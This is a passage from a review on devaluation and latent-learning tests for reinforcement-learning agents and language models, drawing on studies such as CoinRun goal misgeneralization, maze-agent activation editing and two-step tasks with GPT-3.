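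In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated body walk and then suddenly doubled gravity. Agents that kept their whole replay buffer got stuck, with an average return of 256 between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change. Agents that kept only their latest 10,000 experiences averaged 459. When the motors lost half their strength instead, the averages were 173 and 467, respectively. After a milder increase in gravity, the result reversed: agents that kept everything recovered to about 900, while those that kept only recent experiences reached about 716.

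Old experiences in the buffer can still hinder a newer agent's adaptation, and discarding them helps only when most of them are wrong. Most are right in LoCA, where an agent using Yang's method would lose its experiences of T2, much as DreamerV2 did when Wan and colleagues emptied its buffer. Yang's task also did not require the agent to apply a change to places it had not revisited, because gravity changed everywhere at once. The evidence comes from one walking task, with three runs per condition that all started from the same trained agent.

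The second study, *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), found a failure in the policy rather than the world model. It trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence without deleting any experience. By the end, the agent's average return on the second task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, all below the required 0.6. The world model still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task as well as it had when the agent first learned it, but the policy no longer acted on that knowledge.

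Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the policy, using imagined experience of the lost task. DreamerV3's normal reinforcement learning method did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. The skill returned in all three when the agent instead imagined many attempts, used the model to grade them and trained the policy to copy the best quarter. This method needed no new experience of the task, so the information must already have been in the model.

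This was a test of forgetting in a fairly small agent, and the skill it lost had remained useful throughout. But the same gap could make an agent fail a devaluation test. DreamerV3 acts from its trained policy and does not compare possible futures when it chooses. Even if its model correctly predicted a reward of 1 at T1 and 2 at T2, the agent would keep going to T1 until training had changed the policy.

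There is still little direct evidence on whether the newest agents can do what LoCA requires. In their October 2026 review, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues conclude that studies of agents learning a series of tasks have not established whether the agents can revise predictions that have become wrong while keeping those that are still right. The reviewers also take the LoCA results to mean that learning a model and searching it, or generating experience from it, does not guarantee this kind of revision.

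An agent that keeps going to T1 may therefore have no model, an outdated model, or a correct model that its policy does not use. An experimenter cannot distinguish these cases by the agent's choices alone, but can inspect its parts. If the predicted reward at T1 is still too high, or the prediction for T2 has disappeared, the model has not learned or retained the correct rewards. If both predictions are correct, the experimenter can check the agent's predictions of where each action leads and the values it calculates for places far from T1. If those are also correct, the problem is in how the agent uses them to choose actions.

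## How can an outcome be devalued for a network that has stopped learning?

In the LoCA experiments, the experimenters let the agents keep learning while an outcome lost value and froze them only for the test. Developers often permanently fix an agent's weights before anyone asks what the agent is pursuing, and the usual devaluation treatment then has no effect. If an experimenter lowers the reward for reaching a coin from 10 to 0 after training, a network that never receives the reward as an input will compute the same action probabilities as before.

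Calling this a habit would be trivial. Similarly, if a rat keeps pressing a lever after the price of its pellets changes, that doesn't show that it isn't pressing for food.

To lower an outcome's value for the network itself, an experimenter has to change something that the network's choices depend on. The probability of an action a is

π(a | x, m; θ)

where x is the current observation, m is whatever the network has retained from earlier in the episode, and θ is its weights. On the way to an action, the network also computes intermediate activations, which an experimenter can overwrite. There are therefore four ways to devalue an outcome: supply its value in x, let the network learn the value and hold it in m, resume training so that θ changes, or edit the activations.

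### Supplying the value as an input

A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of its goal with every observation. If an agent has learned to reach crosses when the description is "cross" and rings when it is "ring", an experimenter can devalue crosses by changing the description. But the agent could pass this test with a separate habit for each description, so passing would show that it uses the goal input but would not establish that it represents where its moves lead.

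Successor features extend the successor representation from visits to states to amounts of features, such as coins and gems:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ lists how much of each feature the agent expects after action a, with later amounts discounted, and w lists what each feature is worth. Suppose going left leads to 0.9 coins and going right leads to 0.7 gems. If coins and gems are each worth 1, the agent goes left. If coins become worthless, left is worth 0 and right is still worth 0.7, so the agent immediately switches to going right. The formula guarantees that choices depend on w, so passing the test mainly shows that ψ correctly predicts which outcome each action brings.

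An agent can also have an internal need, such as a hunger level that it observes along with its surroundings. Lowering its hunger is the closest counterpart to devaluing food by satiety. If hunger varied throughout training, though, the agent may have learned separately what to do when hungry and when full. A better design would vary hunger in some mazes, keep it high in others, and test the agent with low hunger in the mazes where it had always been hungry. If it sought food less there but still went for water, it would have applied the lower value of food to routes it had never taken while full. A failure would be harder to interpret, since rats often have to eat a food in their new state before its value changes for them.

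Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment, although they did not present it as a devaluation test. Their agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test mazes the ratio was reversed and half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

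The surplus keys had no use, but they still attracted the agent. During training, it had never had more keys than it needed, so it could not have learned that extra keys are useless. Its behaviour could be explained by a habit of approaching keys or by a goal of having as many keys as possible.

### Learning the new value within an episode

A recurrent network passes information from one step to the next, so it can adapt while its weights stay fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained such networks with a model-free algorithm on series of related tasks. At each step, the network received the current observation, its last action and its last reward. Slow training of the weights produced a network whose activity carried out a second, faster kind of learning. Researchers call this arrangement meta-reinforcement learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*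 (2023) describes a similar division in the brain. In a task where the better option kept reversing, learning across sessions relied on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on activity there.

One task was a version of the two-step task. Action A1 led to state S1 on 80% of trials and to S2 on the rest, and A2 did the reverse. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of switching on each trial. The network had 48 memory units. After 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, Wang and colleagues fixed its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes.

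The frozen network behaved like a planner, tending to switch actions after a rare transition led to a reward. The prediction errors of a model-based reference learner accounted for 89% of the variation in one network's prediction errors. The part of a model-free reference learner's errors that did not overlap with the model-based ones accounted for almost none, even though a model-free algorithm had trained the network.

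This works only if the network receives information about reward. In the group's earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), networks performed at chance on a similar two-step task when they did not receive the reward as an input. Wang and colleagues note that a sensory signal that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice, would work just as well.

Another simulation comes closer to devaluation. One of two targets gave a reward and the other did not, and the two occasionally swapped roles without warning. After a frozen network had experienced the swap at one target, its prediction error also changed the next time the other target appeared, as dopamine signals do in monkeys. The network had revised the value of a target it had not encountered since the swap. But the targets had always changed together in training, so the network may have learned this as a rule.

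### Planning or a learned rule?

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that an agent can imitate planning on two-step tasks without ever working out where its actions lead. The agent infers which state currently gives more reward, then follows a fixed rule to choose A1 if that state is S1 and A2 if it is S2.

With the probabilities from the 2018 task, suppose the agent starts out undecided and then finds a reward in S1. The probability that S1 is the better state becomes

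0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

or 0.88 after allowing for a possible switch before the next trial. A planner then calculates that A1 will pay off about 68% of the time and A2 about 32%, and picks A1. The rule-following agent needs only to notice that 0.88 is more than a half, and it picks A1 too.

Recurrent networks may well learn the rule. Ji-An (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, fitted several kinds of model to the choices of trained networks. Planning models and rule-following models fitted best, but only the rule-following models' choice probabilities matched the networks' from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' internal activity also moved closer to what the rule requires.

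Changing the transitions would help distinguish a planner from a rule-follower. If A1 began to lead mostly to S2, a planner that had detected the change would switch its choice, while a rule-follower would still select A1 whenever S1 was better. The experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* included occasional reversals of this kind to keep subjects from relying on such rules. Wang and colleagues kept the transitions constant, so their networks did not need to learn anything beyond the rule.

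Their result therefore shows that a network with fixed weights can act on the current value of an outcome, but it is weak evidence that the network has learned which outcomes its actions produce. A stricter test would follow Tolman and Gleitman's T-maze experiment. The experimenter would place the network in S1 several times without reward or a prior choice, and then offer it A1 and A2. The outcome should be one whose value never changed during training, because otherwise the network may have learned only what to do after each kind of change.

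A recurrent network also learns during the test, because an unrewarded trial is evidence that the state has become poor. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the contents of the network's memory just after the devaluation and measuring its first choice from that copy as many times as necessary, whereas a rat makes only one first choice.

The same question applies to more capable recurrent agents. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents that foraged among predators and shrinking food patches. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a recurrent network that revises its policy from imagined experience, as Dyna does, but through changes in its activity while its weights stay fixed. Such a network might pass the stricter test by using what it has learned about the consequences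 of its actions.

### Resuming training near the outcome

Many agents have neither a value input nor a memory. An experimenter can devalue an outcome for these agents by resuming training only in a small area around it, where reaching it now brings a penalty. The experimenter then freezes the network again and tests the agent from far away, much as in LoCA.

An agent that has learned only a policy should usually fail the test. Training near a coin changes how it responds to images like those seen there, and its choices farther away change only because the same weights process both. These shared weights also make a pass ambiguous. An agent that learns to turn left in a brick corridor containing a penalized coin may start turning left in other brick corridors, wherever they lead.

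As a control, a second copy of the agent can be trained in the same surroundings but penalized for a different object. If only the copy penalized for coins later avoids routes that lead to distant coins, similar surroundings would be a poor explanation. The result would show that the agent's choices far from the coins depend on something it has stored about coins in particular.

The size of the new reward also matters. Many agents learn with the help of a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. If a coin that used to give a reward of 10 now gives 0, the critic's estimate is at first too high, and the resulting negative prediction error makes the agent less likely to approach the coin. Once the critic has learned to expect 0, the error disappears. If nothing else in the area gives a reward either, training no longer favours other actions over approaching the coin. Attaching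 a penalty to the coin or placing a better outcome nearby avoids this problem.

Training the agent on something else isn't enough to devalue the old outcome. Brown and Young found that agents retrained to reach a different object still favoured features of the first.

### Editing what the network represents

Editing a network's activations requires no further training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents. During its training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere and the route to it diverged from the route to the top-right corner, the agent reached the cheese in about 71% of mazes.

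About halfway through the network, the team found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They tested whether the network used these channels by replacing their activity with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself was more effective at redirecting the agent, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the team had not found.

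These edits change where the cheese appears to be without changing its value to the agent. To weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present and with it absent, and took the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. However, the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the agent may have ignored the cheese because it couldn't detect it, not because it valued it less.

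An edit counts as devaluation only if the network still represents the cheese and its location. An experimenter could check this by training a simple classifier to read the location from later activations. The edit should also work wherever the cheese is and leave the network's pursuit of other things unchanged. An edit that met these conditions would be strong evidence that the network represents what an outcome is separately from how much it is worth, which is Shea and colleagues' main requirement for goal-directed control.

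Some agents may have no such representation to edit. A preliminary study looked for one in a transformer network with about 5 million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Linear classifiers could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but classifiers applied to the raw observations did just as well. Shifting the activations in the directions the classifiers had found did not give the agent new goals.

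Transplanting weights was more successful. The researcher trained copies of the agent on narrow tasks, such as hunting cows, and then moved some of the changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough for it to do the narrow task as well as the copy did. The researcher interpreted these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no general ability to reason over long periods that could be aimed at a new goal. (Such an ability might still exist in a form that linear classifiers can't detect.)

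If this interpretation is right, the transplanted weights make the agent respond more strongly to cows. Removing those weights would make it hunt less, but only because the experimenter had weakened the response, so the result would not show that the response had depended on what cows were worth.

### A proposed test for CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows how hard it can be to choose what to devalue. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Reaching it gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. It sees one frame at a time and has no memory.

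When the coin was in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. Even an agent trained without those levels missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have weakly attracted it.

The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference. Yet when the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. An agent of this kind does not use its critic to choose actions, so lowering the critic's estimates after training would not change its behaviour.

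There are three simple hypotheses about this agent: it seeks the coin, it seeks the end of the level, or it moves right by reflex. The tests with randomly placed coins are strong evidence against the first. The test with a permeable wall shows that the agent is not trying to reach the wall itself, but getting as far right as possible could be either a goal or a reflex.

The agent has no input for the coin's value and no memory, so an experimenter can't devalue the coin by changing that input or by letting the agent learn within an episode. Training a new agent with a value input and memory, using coins that vary in value, would not test the original agent. The varying value would also give the new agent a reason to pay attention to coins, just as random placement did. The remaining options are to train the original agent further near the outcome or to edit its activations.

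A proposed test, with predictions derived from the three hypotheses, uses three copies of the trained agent. The first copy trains in short rooms where it loses 10 points for touching a coin, which is sometimes to its left and sometimes to its right. The second trains on the last stretch of levels without coins and loses 10 points for reaching the end. The third is a control that trains in both settings but loses 10 points only for touching a blue crate.

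The experimenter then freezes all three and tests them in new levels. Some have a coin on a side branch that doesn't lead to the end. In others, the route to the end starts to the left, and going right leads to a dead end.

| If the original agent | After coins become costly, it | After the end becomes costly, it |
|---|---|---|
| seeks the coin | stops taking branches to coins | still takes branches to coins |
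| seeks the end | still heads for the end | stops taking routes to the end, even those that begin by going left |
| moves right by reflex | still moves right | moves right as before, or moves right less everywhere |

Devaluing the coin cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the end of the level from one acting by reflex, because both should carry on as before. An experimenter who devalued only the coin might therefore call the agent habitual when it was pursuing the end of the level. The experimenter can safely guess that a hungry rat is working for food, but doesn't know which outcome an agent is pursuing after goal misgeneralization. Unchanged behavior may then only mean that the experimenter devalued the wrong outcome.

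Devaluing the end separates the two remaining hypotheses only if some levels have routes to the end that begin by going left. The extra training punishes moving right near the end, which could weaken moving right in general. In a hypothetical example, the control copy takes the left-hand route to the end in 60% of levels and the copy penalized for reaching the end takes it in 20%, while both still go right in 90% of corridors that lead elsewhere. A weakened reflex to move right would not produce that pattern. If the original agent never takes the left-hand route, the reflex is already the better explanation, so the devaluation test is unnecessary.

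Because the agent has no memory, it can choose between routes only from what is on the screen, so the end has to be in view. This limits the test, because the extra training might simply have turned an attractive sight into a repellent one. The same explanation was possible for how rats chose in the T-maze.

### Outcome value or cue strength?

The consistent preferences that Brown and Young found in maze agents could likewise reflect only cue strength, meaning how strongly an agent responds to the sight of each object. Brown and Young can also predict these preferences from an agent's training history, using a model inspired by theories of associative learning in animals. The model gives each visual feature, such as red or cross-shaped, a weight, and an object's score is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises these weights until the object's score reaches a fixed target.

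In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn, and each feature of the training object gains

(T − v) / n

where T is the target, v is the object's current score and n is its number of features. Suppose T is 4 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. The agent then trains on a black cross, which already has a score of 2 because of its shape. The remaining 2 points are divided equally, so cross rises to 3 and black rises to 1. The agent should now prefer a red diamond to a black diamond, by 2 to 1, although it trained on black more recently. In the model this means that it chooses the red one about 73% of the time, leaving out runs in which it reaches neither.

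The example reproduces three patterns that Brown and Young found in their agents. Features from the first stage of training kept their value, features that appeared in both stages became stronger, and existing values held back the learning of new ones. The last pattern resembles what psychologists call blocking in animals. For example, a rat that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

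The full model lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. It did better than a version that used only the most recent training goal, but only slightly better than one that left out the order of the stages, so order seems to explain little of the variation.

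The model predicts the agent's preferences without representing what happens when the agent reaches an object, or what that is worth. Its success does not show that the agent lacks outcome values, because an agent that valued the objects could show the same preferences.

Other studies of maze agents point more directly to cue strength. Langosco and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. A yellow object appears in both the red and the green channels of an image, and an agent can learn to detect it through either. Given a choice between a red line and a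 green line on a black background, about half the agents preferred each, although they differed only in their random training seed. Each agent's preference seemed to depend largely on which channel it had happened to rely on.

Mini and colleagues found that the cheese-seeking agent's straight-line distance from the cheese helped to predict whether it would go there, even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path. If the agent weighed the value of the cheese against the effort of reaching it, its choice should depend on the number of steps. Straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is more likely to matter if the agent responds to the sight of cheese nearby.

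Let c be the strength of an agent's response to the sight of an object, and v the part of its preference that depends on the outcome's current value. If the two add together, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

(c_A + v_A) − (c_B + v_B)

Choices between objects reveal only the sum v + c for each object, however many pairs an experimenter tests. Devaluing A changes v_A but should leave c_A unchanged. If the agent chose A 88% of the time before devaluation and 62% afterwards, the log-odds fell from 2 to 0.5, so at least 1.5 of A's score depended on its value.

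That calculation fails if the treatment also changes how the agent responds to the sight of A, as a penalty for touching A probably would. The solution is to make the two actions look alike, as Dickinson and colleagues did with the pole. An agent with a memory could learn that one of two identical doors leads to a red cross and the other to a blue ring. It would then encounter the cross in a separate room and receive a penalty before choosing between the doors. If it chose the door to the ring, neither the look of the doors nor the sight of the cross could explain the choice, since the cross would be hidden until the agent had chosen.

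## What have devaluation and latent learning tests shown in language models?

Language models raise a problem that rats and maze agents do not, because their training text already describes the test. That text includes papers on overtrained rats, textbook accounts of habits, and many stories of people who gave something up once it lost its value. An experimenter can also simply tell a language model that an outcome is now worthless.

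Suppose a model has been earning gold tokens with one button and silver tokens with another, and then receives a message that gold no longer counts. If the model switches to the silver button, it may have combined what it learned about the buttons with the new value of gold. It may also have treated the message as an instruction, or simply continued the text in the usual way. If it keeps pressing the gold button after hundreds of trials, that is no better as evidence of a habit, because psychology texts describe overtrained subjects doing the same and the model may be reproducing that pattern.

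Schulz and Scheuber measured how far such extrapolation from text can go. In an earlier study, other researchers found that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after trauma stories and fell after relaxation texts. Schulz and Scheuber showed the materials to three models from other developers and asked what a person would score. The models predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the original result could reflect either an anxiety-like state or a continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber recommend making the same kind of forecast before any experiment that works through text. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that a prompt can hint at the mental state under study and lead a model to play a character who has it.

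### A design with identical copies

Schulz and Scheuber also proposed a devaluation experiment that takes this problem into account. It compares weak goal-directed control and excess habit as explanations for why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are insensitive to devaluation. The first explanation holds that these people know too little about which outcome each response produces.

The experimenter trains two identical copies of a language-model agent, one briefly and one at length, by rewarding certain responses to certain cues. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that it has lost its value, and tests both copies without feedback. The experimenter also checks whether the agent can identify which outcome each response earns.

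Another copy receives no training, only a written account of the training history. If this "told copy" behaves like the trained one, the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of a description. The told copy must first show on some other task that it can use such a description. Finally, the experimenter silences the network's direct pathway from the cue to the response.

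| If the agent keeps responding because of | Effect of training length | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak goal-directed control | Insensitive after short and long training alike | Impaired | Still insensitive |
| excess habit | Insensitive only after long training | Intact | Sensitive again |

The first two tests may reveal little, because descriptions of habits in the training text could lead a model to show the excess-habit pattern. Silencing is more informative because it changes the network but not the prompt, so extrapolation from the prompt cannot explain any resulting change in behavior.

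But to use silencing, an experimenter must be able to tell an agent's goal-directed and habitual parts apart, and an ordinary language model may not have such parts. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a goal controller, a habit controller and an arbiter between them. Switching off the habit controller would probably make the agent sensitive to devaluation again, but mainly because its designers built it that way.

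The unannounced devaluation could also fail to reach the agent. A common way to train language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the response's own reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the separate phase earns zero, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards. The phase would also need to offer a better option, such as a free choice between the worthless outcome and one that still earns a reward.

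Williams suggests conveying value without words by pushing a model's activations along an axis that other researchers have found tracks how well a task is going. An experimenter could let a model explore a maze, push its activations up or down this axis after each move, and see whether it learns to seek some tiles and avoid others. The experimenter would then reverse the pushes. This test allows ordinary relearning, because the new pushes follow the same moves being tested. It would become a devaluation test if the experimenter paired a tile the model had learned to seek with the negative push outside the maze, then observed the model's first moves back inside.

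No published study appears to have run either proposed experiment. The closest work to the training phase of Schulz and Scheuber's experiment is their own earlier study of sixteen pairs of copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The comparison isolates the causal link between action and reward, much as contingency degradation does. But the study had no told copy, so it doesn't rule out that a description would produce the same effect.

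### Changed consequences, offers and incentives

Some studies have changed the consequences of a language model's actions, or the value of those consequences, without running a devaluation test. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) report in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* that ChatGPT tends to keep following a rule after the consequences of its actions have changed, a tendency well documented in people. This is weak evidence of habit, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a model that follows a stated rule despite recent feedback may only be doing what it was trained to do.

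*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a task in which people stick with a goal long after a better one is available. The researchers ran each model 40 times. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people do but completed fewer goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed fewer goals, and when it switched, it was worse than people at picking the best alternative. In this task a goal loses relative value while the model is pursuing it, whereas a devaluation test changes an outcome's value while the action is not being performed.

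*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested more directly whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. It gave seven models pairs of prompts for the same piece of work, such as an essay or a translation. The prompts in each pair differed only in the promised result of success, such as whose lives it would save. Judges who could not see the promise then compared the two pieces. The paper describes a "utility-behavior gap" between what the models prefer and how well they work. This could mean that the stated outcomes have little influence on the models' actions. But a model that always writes as well as it can cannot do better for an outcome it prefers, so a fairer test would let it choose which of two tasks to do.

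### GPT-3 and the two-step task

The best-known result on planning in a language model comes from *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022). Binz and Schulz turned the two-step task into a story in which each of two spaceships flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On each planet, aliens hand over treasure or junk. GPT-3 played 200 games of 20 trials each, and after each trial the experimenters added its choice and the result to the prompt.

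GPT-3 was less likely to choose the same spaceship again after finding treasure by a rare route (t = −6.16, p < 0.001). It was more likely to do so after finding junk by a rare route, though this effect was much weaker (t = 2.33, p = 0.01). Both effects are signs of model-based learning.

Schulz and Scheuber cite this result as evidence that a language-model agent can show goal-directed learning, but it doesn't establish this. The spaceships' usual destinations never changed, so GPT-3 could have followed a fixed rule about which ship to take when a given planet was giving high rewards, as recurrent networks seem to do. The two-step task was also already well known. Binz and Schulz warn that GPT-3's training text may have contained the psychological puzzles they gave it. For this reason, they used a program to generate their longer tasks, which made the sequence of events new but kept the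 published task structure.

Another of their experiments is closer to the belief criterion. They showed GPT-3 records of which of three substances, A, B and C, were present in 20 wine casks. They then told it either that A causes both B and C, or that B causes A, which causes C. Adding B to a cask by hand should produce more C only in the second case. GPT-3 made the same predictions in both cases, so its correct answers in the first were probably accidental. An agent with that weakness might choose well in the two-step task without grasping that its choice affects where it ends up.

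GPT-3 also tended to repeat options that had recently appeared in the prompt, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz suspect that this comes partly from training on text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. This tendency resembles a habit formed by repetition alone, but it lasts only as long as the prompt.

### Revaluation in text

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier studies for relying on anecdotes, ignoring contamination of the training text or lacking control conditions. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on tasks that included revaluation problems, in which a model had to revise its choice after the rewards or routes changed. The models handled some simple structures but often proposed routes that did not exist or went round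 in loops.

These failures are now mainly of historical interest. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* that models above about ten billion parameters could infer relationships the text had not stated, even between made-up names that could not have appeared in training. The models mostly stored separate links between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it, which makes them more like a model-based learner than a successor-representation learner.

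Even a perfect score on revaluation problems in text wouldn't show that a language model would overcome a habit. The model gets the layout, the rewards and the change in a single prompt, and it has never been trained to take any particular route, so it has no habit to overcome. For the same reason, its wrong answers can't be attributed to habit.

Qin and colleagues' other method may be more useful for devaluation tests. They altered a small set of the network's internal values to implant "false memories" of how items were related, and the model's answers changed as predicted. An experimenter could give an agent the false memory that the left button earns silver, when it really earns gold, and then announce that gold is worthless. If the agent then presses left, its choice depends on a stored link between the action and its outcome.

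### A key with nothing to open

One language model agent resembles the maze agent that hoarded keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a small grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

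The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent with no preference would collect it about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

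The key therefore influenced the agent's path even though the key did nothing. The agent may have moved toward it because keys are nearly always worth having in ordinary text and games. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key mattered. But the key in these layouts had no value to lose. A devaluation test would have the agent open doors with keys for many episodes, remove the doors, and compare how much it pursued keys with how much a copy that had practised on something else did.

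Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the agent's activations. The classifiers could recover a rough map showing the agent's position and the goal, as well as some of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. The same method could show whether the network represents a useless key as a destination or only as an object on the way.

### Learning what the task does not require

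Devaluation and latent learning tests both require using old knowledge for a new purpose. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are bad at this when the knowledge is in their weights. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but often not "Who taught Aristotle?" It can answer both if the sentence is in the prompt.

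The experiments used transformers trained from scratch, so the models had no psychology literature to draw on. In one experiment, each model learned many codebooks that translated 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in a coded message during training. The model could recite these definitions, and it could use the held-out pairs when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in its prompt, it scored close to zero on messages made from those pairs. In another experiment, models learned 20,000 facts and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. They also scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

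The third experiment used a maze with 20 objects. Agents practised going to 15 of them and passed the other 5 many times without ever having to reach them. Some agents learned by reinforcement and others by copying the best routes. Both kinds were later much worse at reaching the 5 objects they had only passed than the 15 they had practised reaching. The reinforcement learners had also been trained to reconstruct what they saw, so they had not simply ignored it.

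The researchers then gave new models a memory of past episodes by placing at least one relevant episode in the model's context before each task, usually among irrelevant ones. These models did very well on the codes and the reversals, and significantly better in the mazes, though still far from perfectly. The researchers chose the relevant episode themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could find it. The models also needed training examples of using information within a single context. Without those examples, accuracy fell to around 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codes, even with the memory.

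The maze experiment resembles Tolman's less closely than its name suggests. Blodgett's rats got no food in the maze for days, whereas these agents were constantly either earning rewards for finding other objects or copying good routes to them. The experiment is more like those in which a thirsty rat runs past food on its way to water and later becomes hungry. Lampinen and colleagues describe success on such tests as an established ability of rats, but rats have not passed them reliably, so an agent that fails to find an object it had no reason to seek may not be so different from a rat.

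The results also matter for Schulz and Scheuber's design. Suppose one phase of training teaches an agent that the left button earns gold, and another teaches it that gold is worthless. To pass the test, the agent has to combine two facts that its training never put together. Lampinen and colleagues cite other work in which language models failed at this kind of inference. An agent that failed in this way would keep pressing left after both short and long training, even though it knew what the button earns, and it would stay insensitive to devaluation after silencing. This pattern matches neither row of the table. An agent that writes out its reasoning might recall both facts and then connect them, so the experimenter should test it both with and without written reasoning.

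What a network learns about a maze also depends on whether it had a goal during training. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* compared small GPT-2 models trained to predict random walks through a grid with others trained to produce shortest paths. The two groups learned fundamentally different methods, and the model trained on random walks developed a robust, map-like representation of the space. Its training is closer to a rat's exploration of a maze without food, but finding a map in the activations does not show that the model would improve suddenly when given a goal, as rats do when food appears.

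### Training without rewards

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim to have found the full pattern. They trained models on mathematics problems, first without rewards and then with a reward for each correct answer, and compared them with models rewarded throughout. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six sets of test problems.

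| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded phase | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

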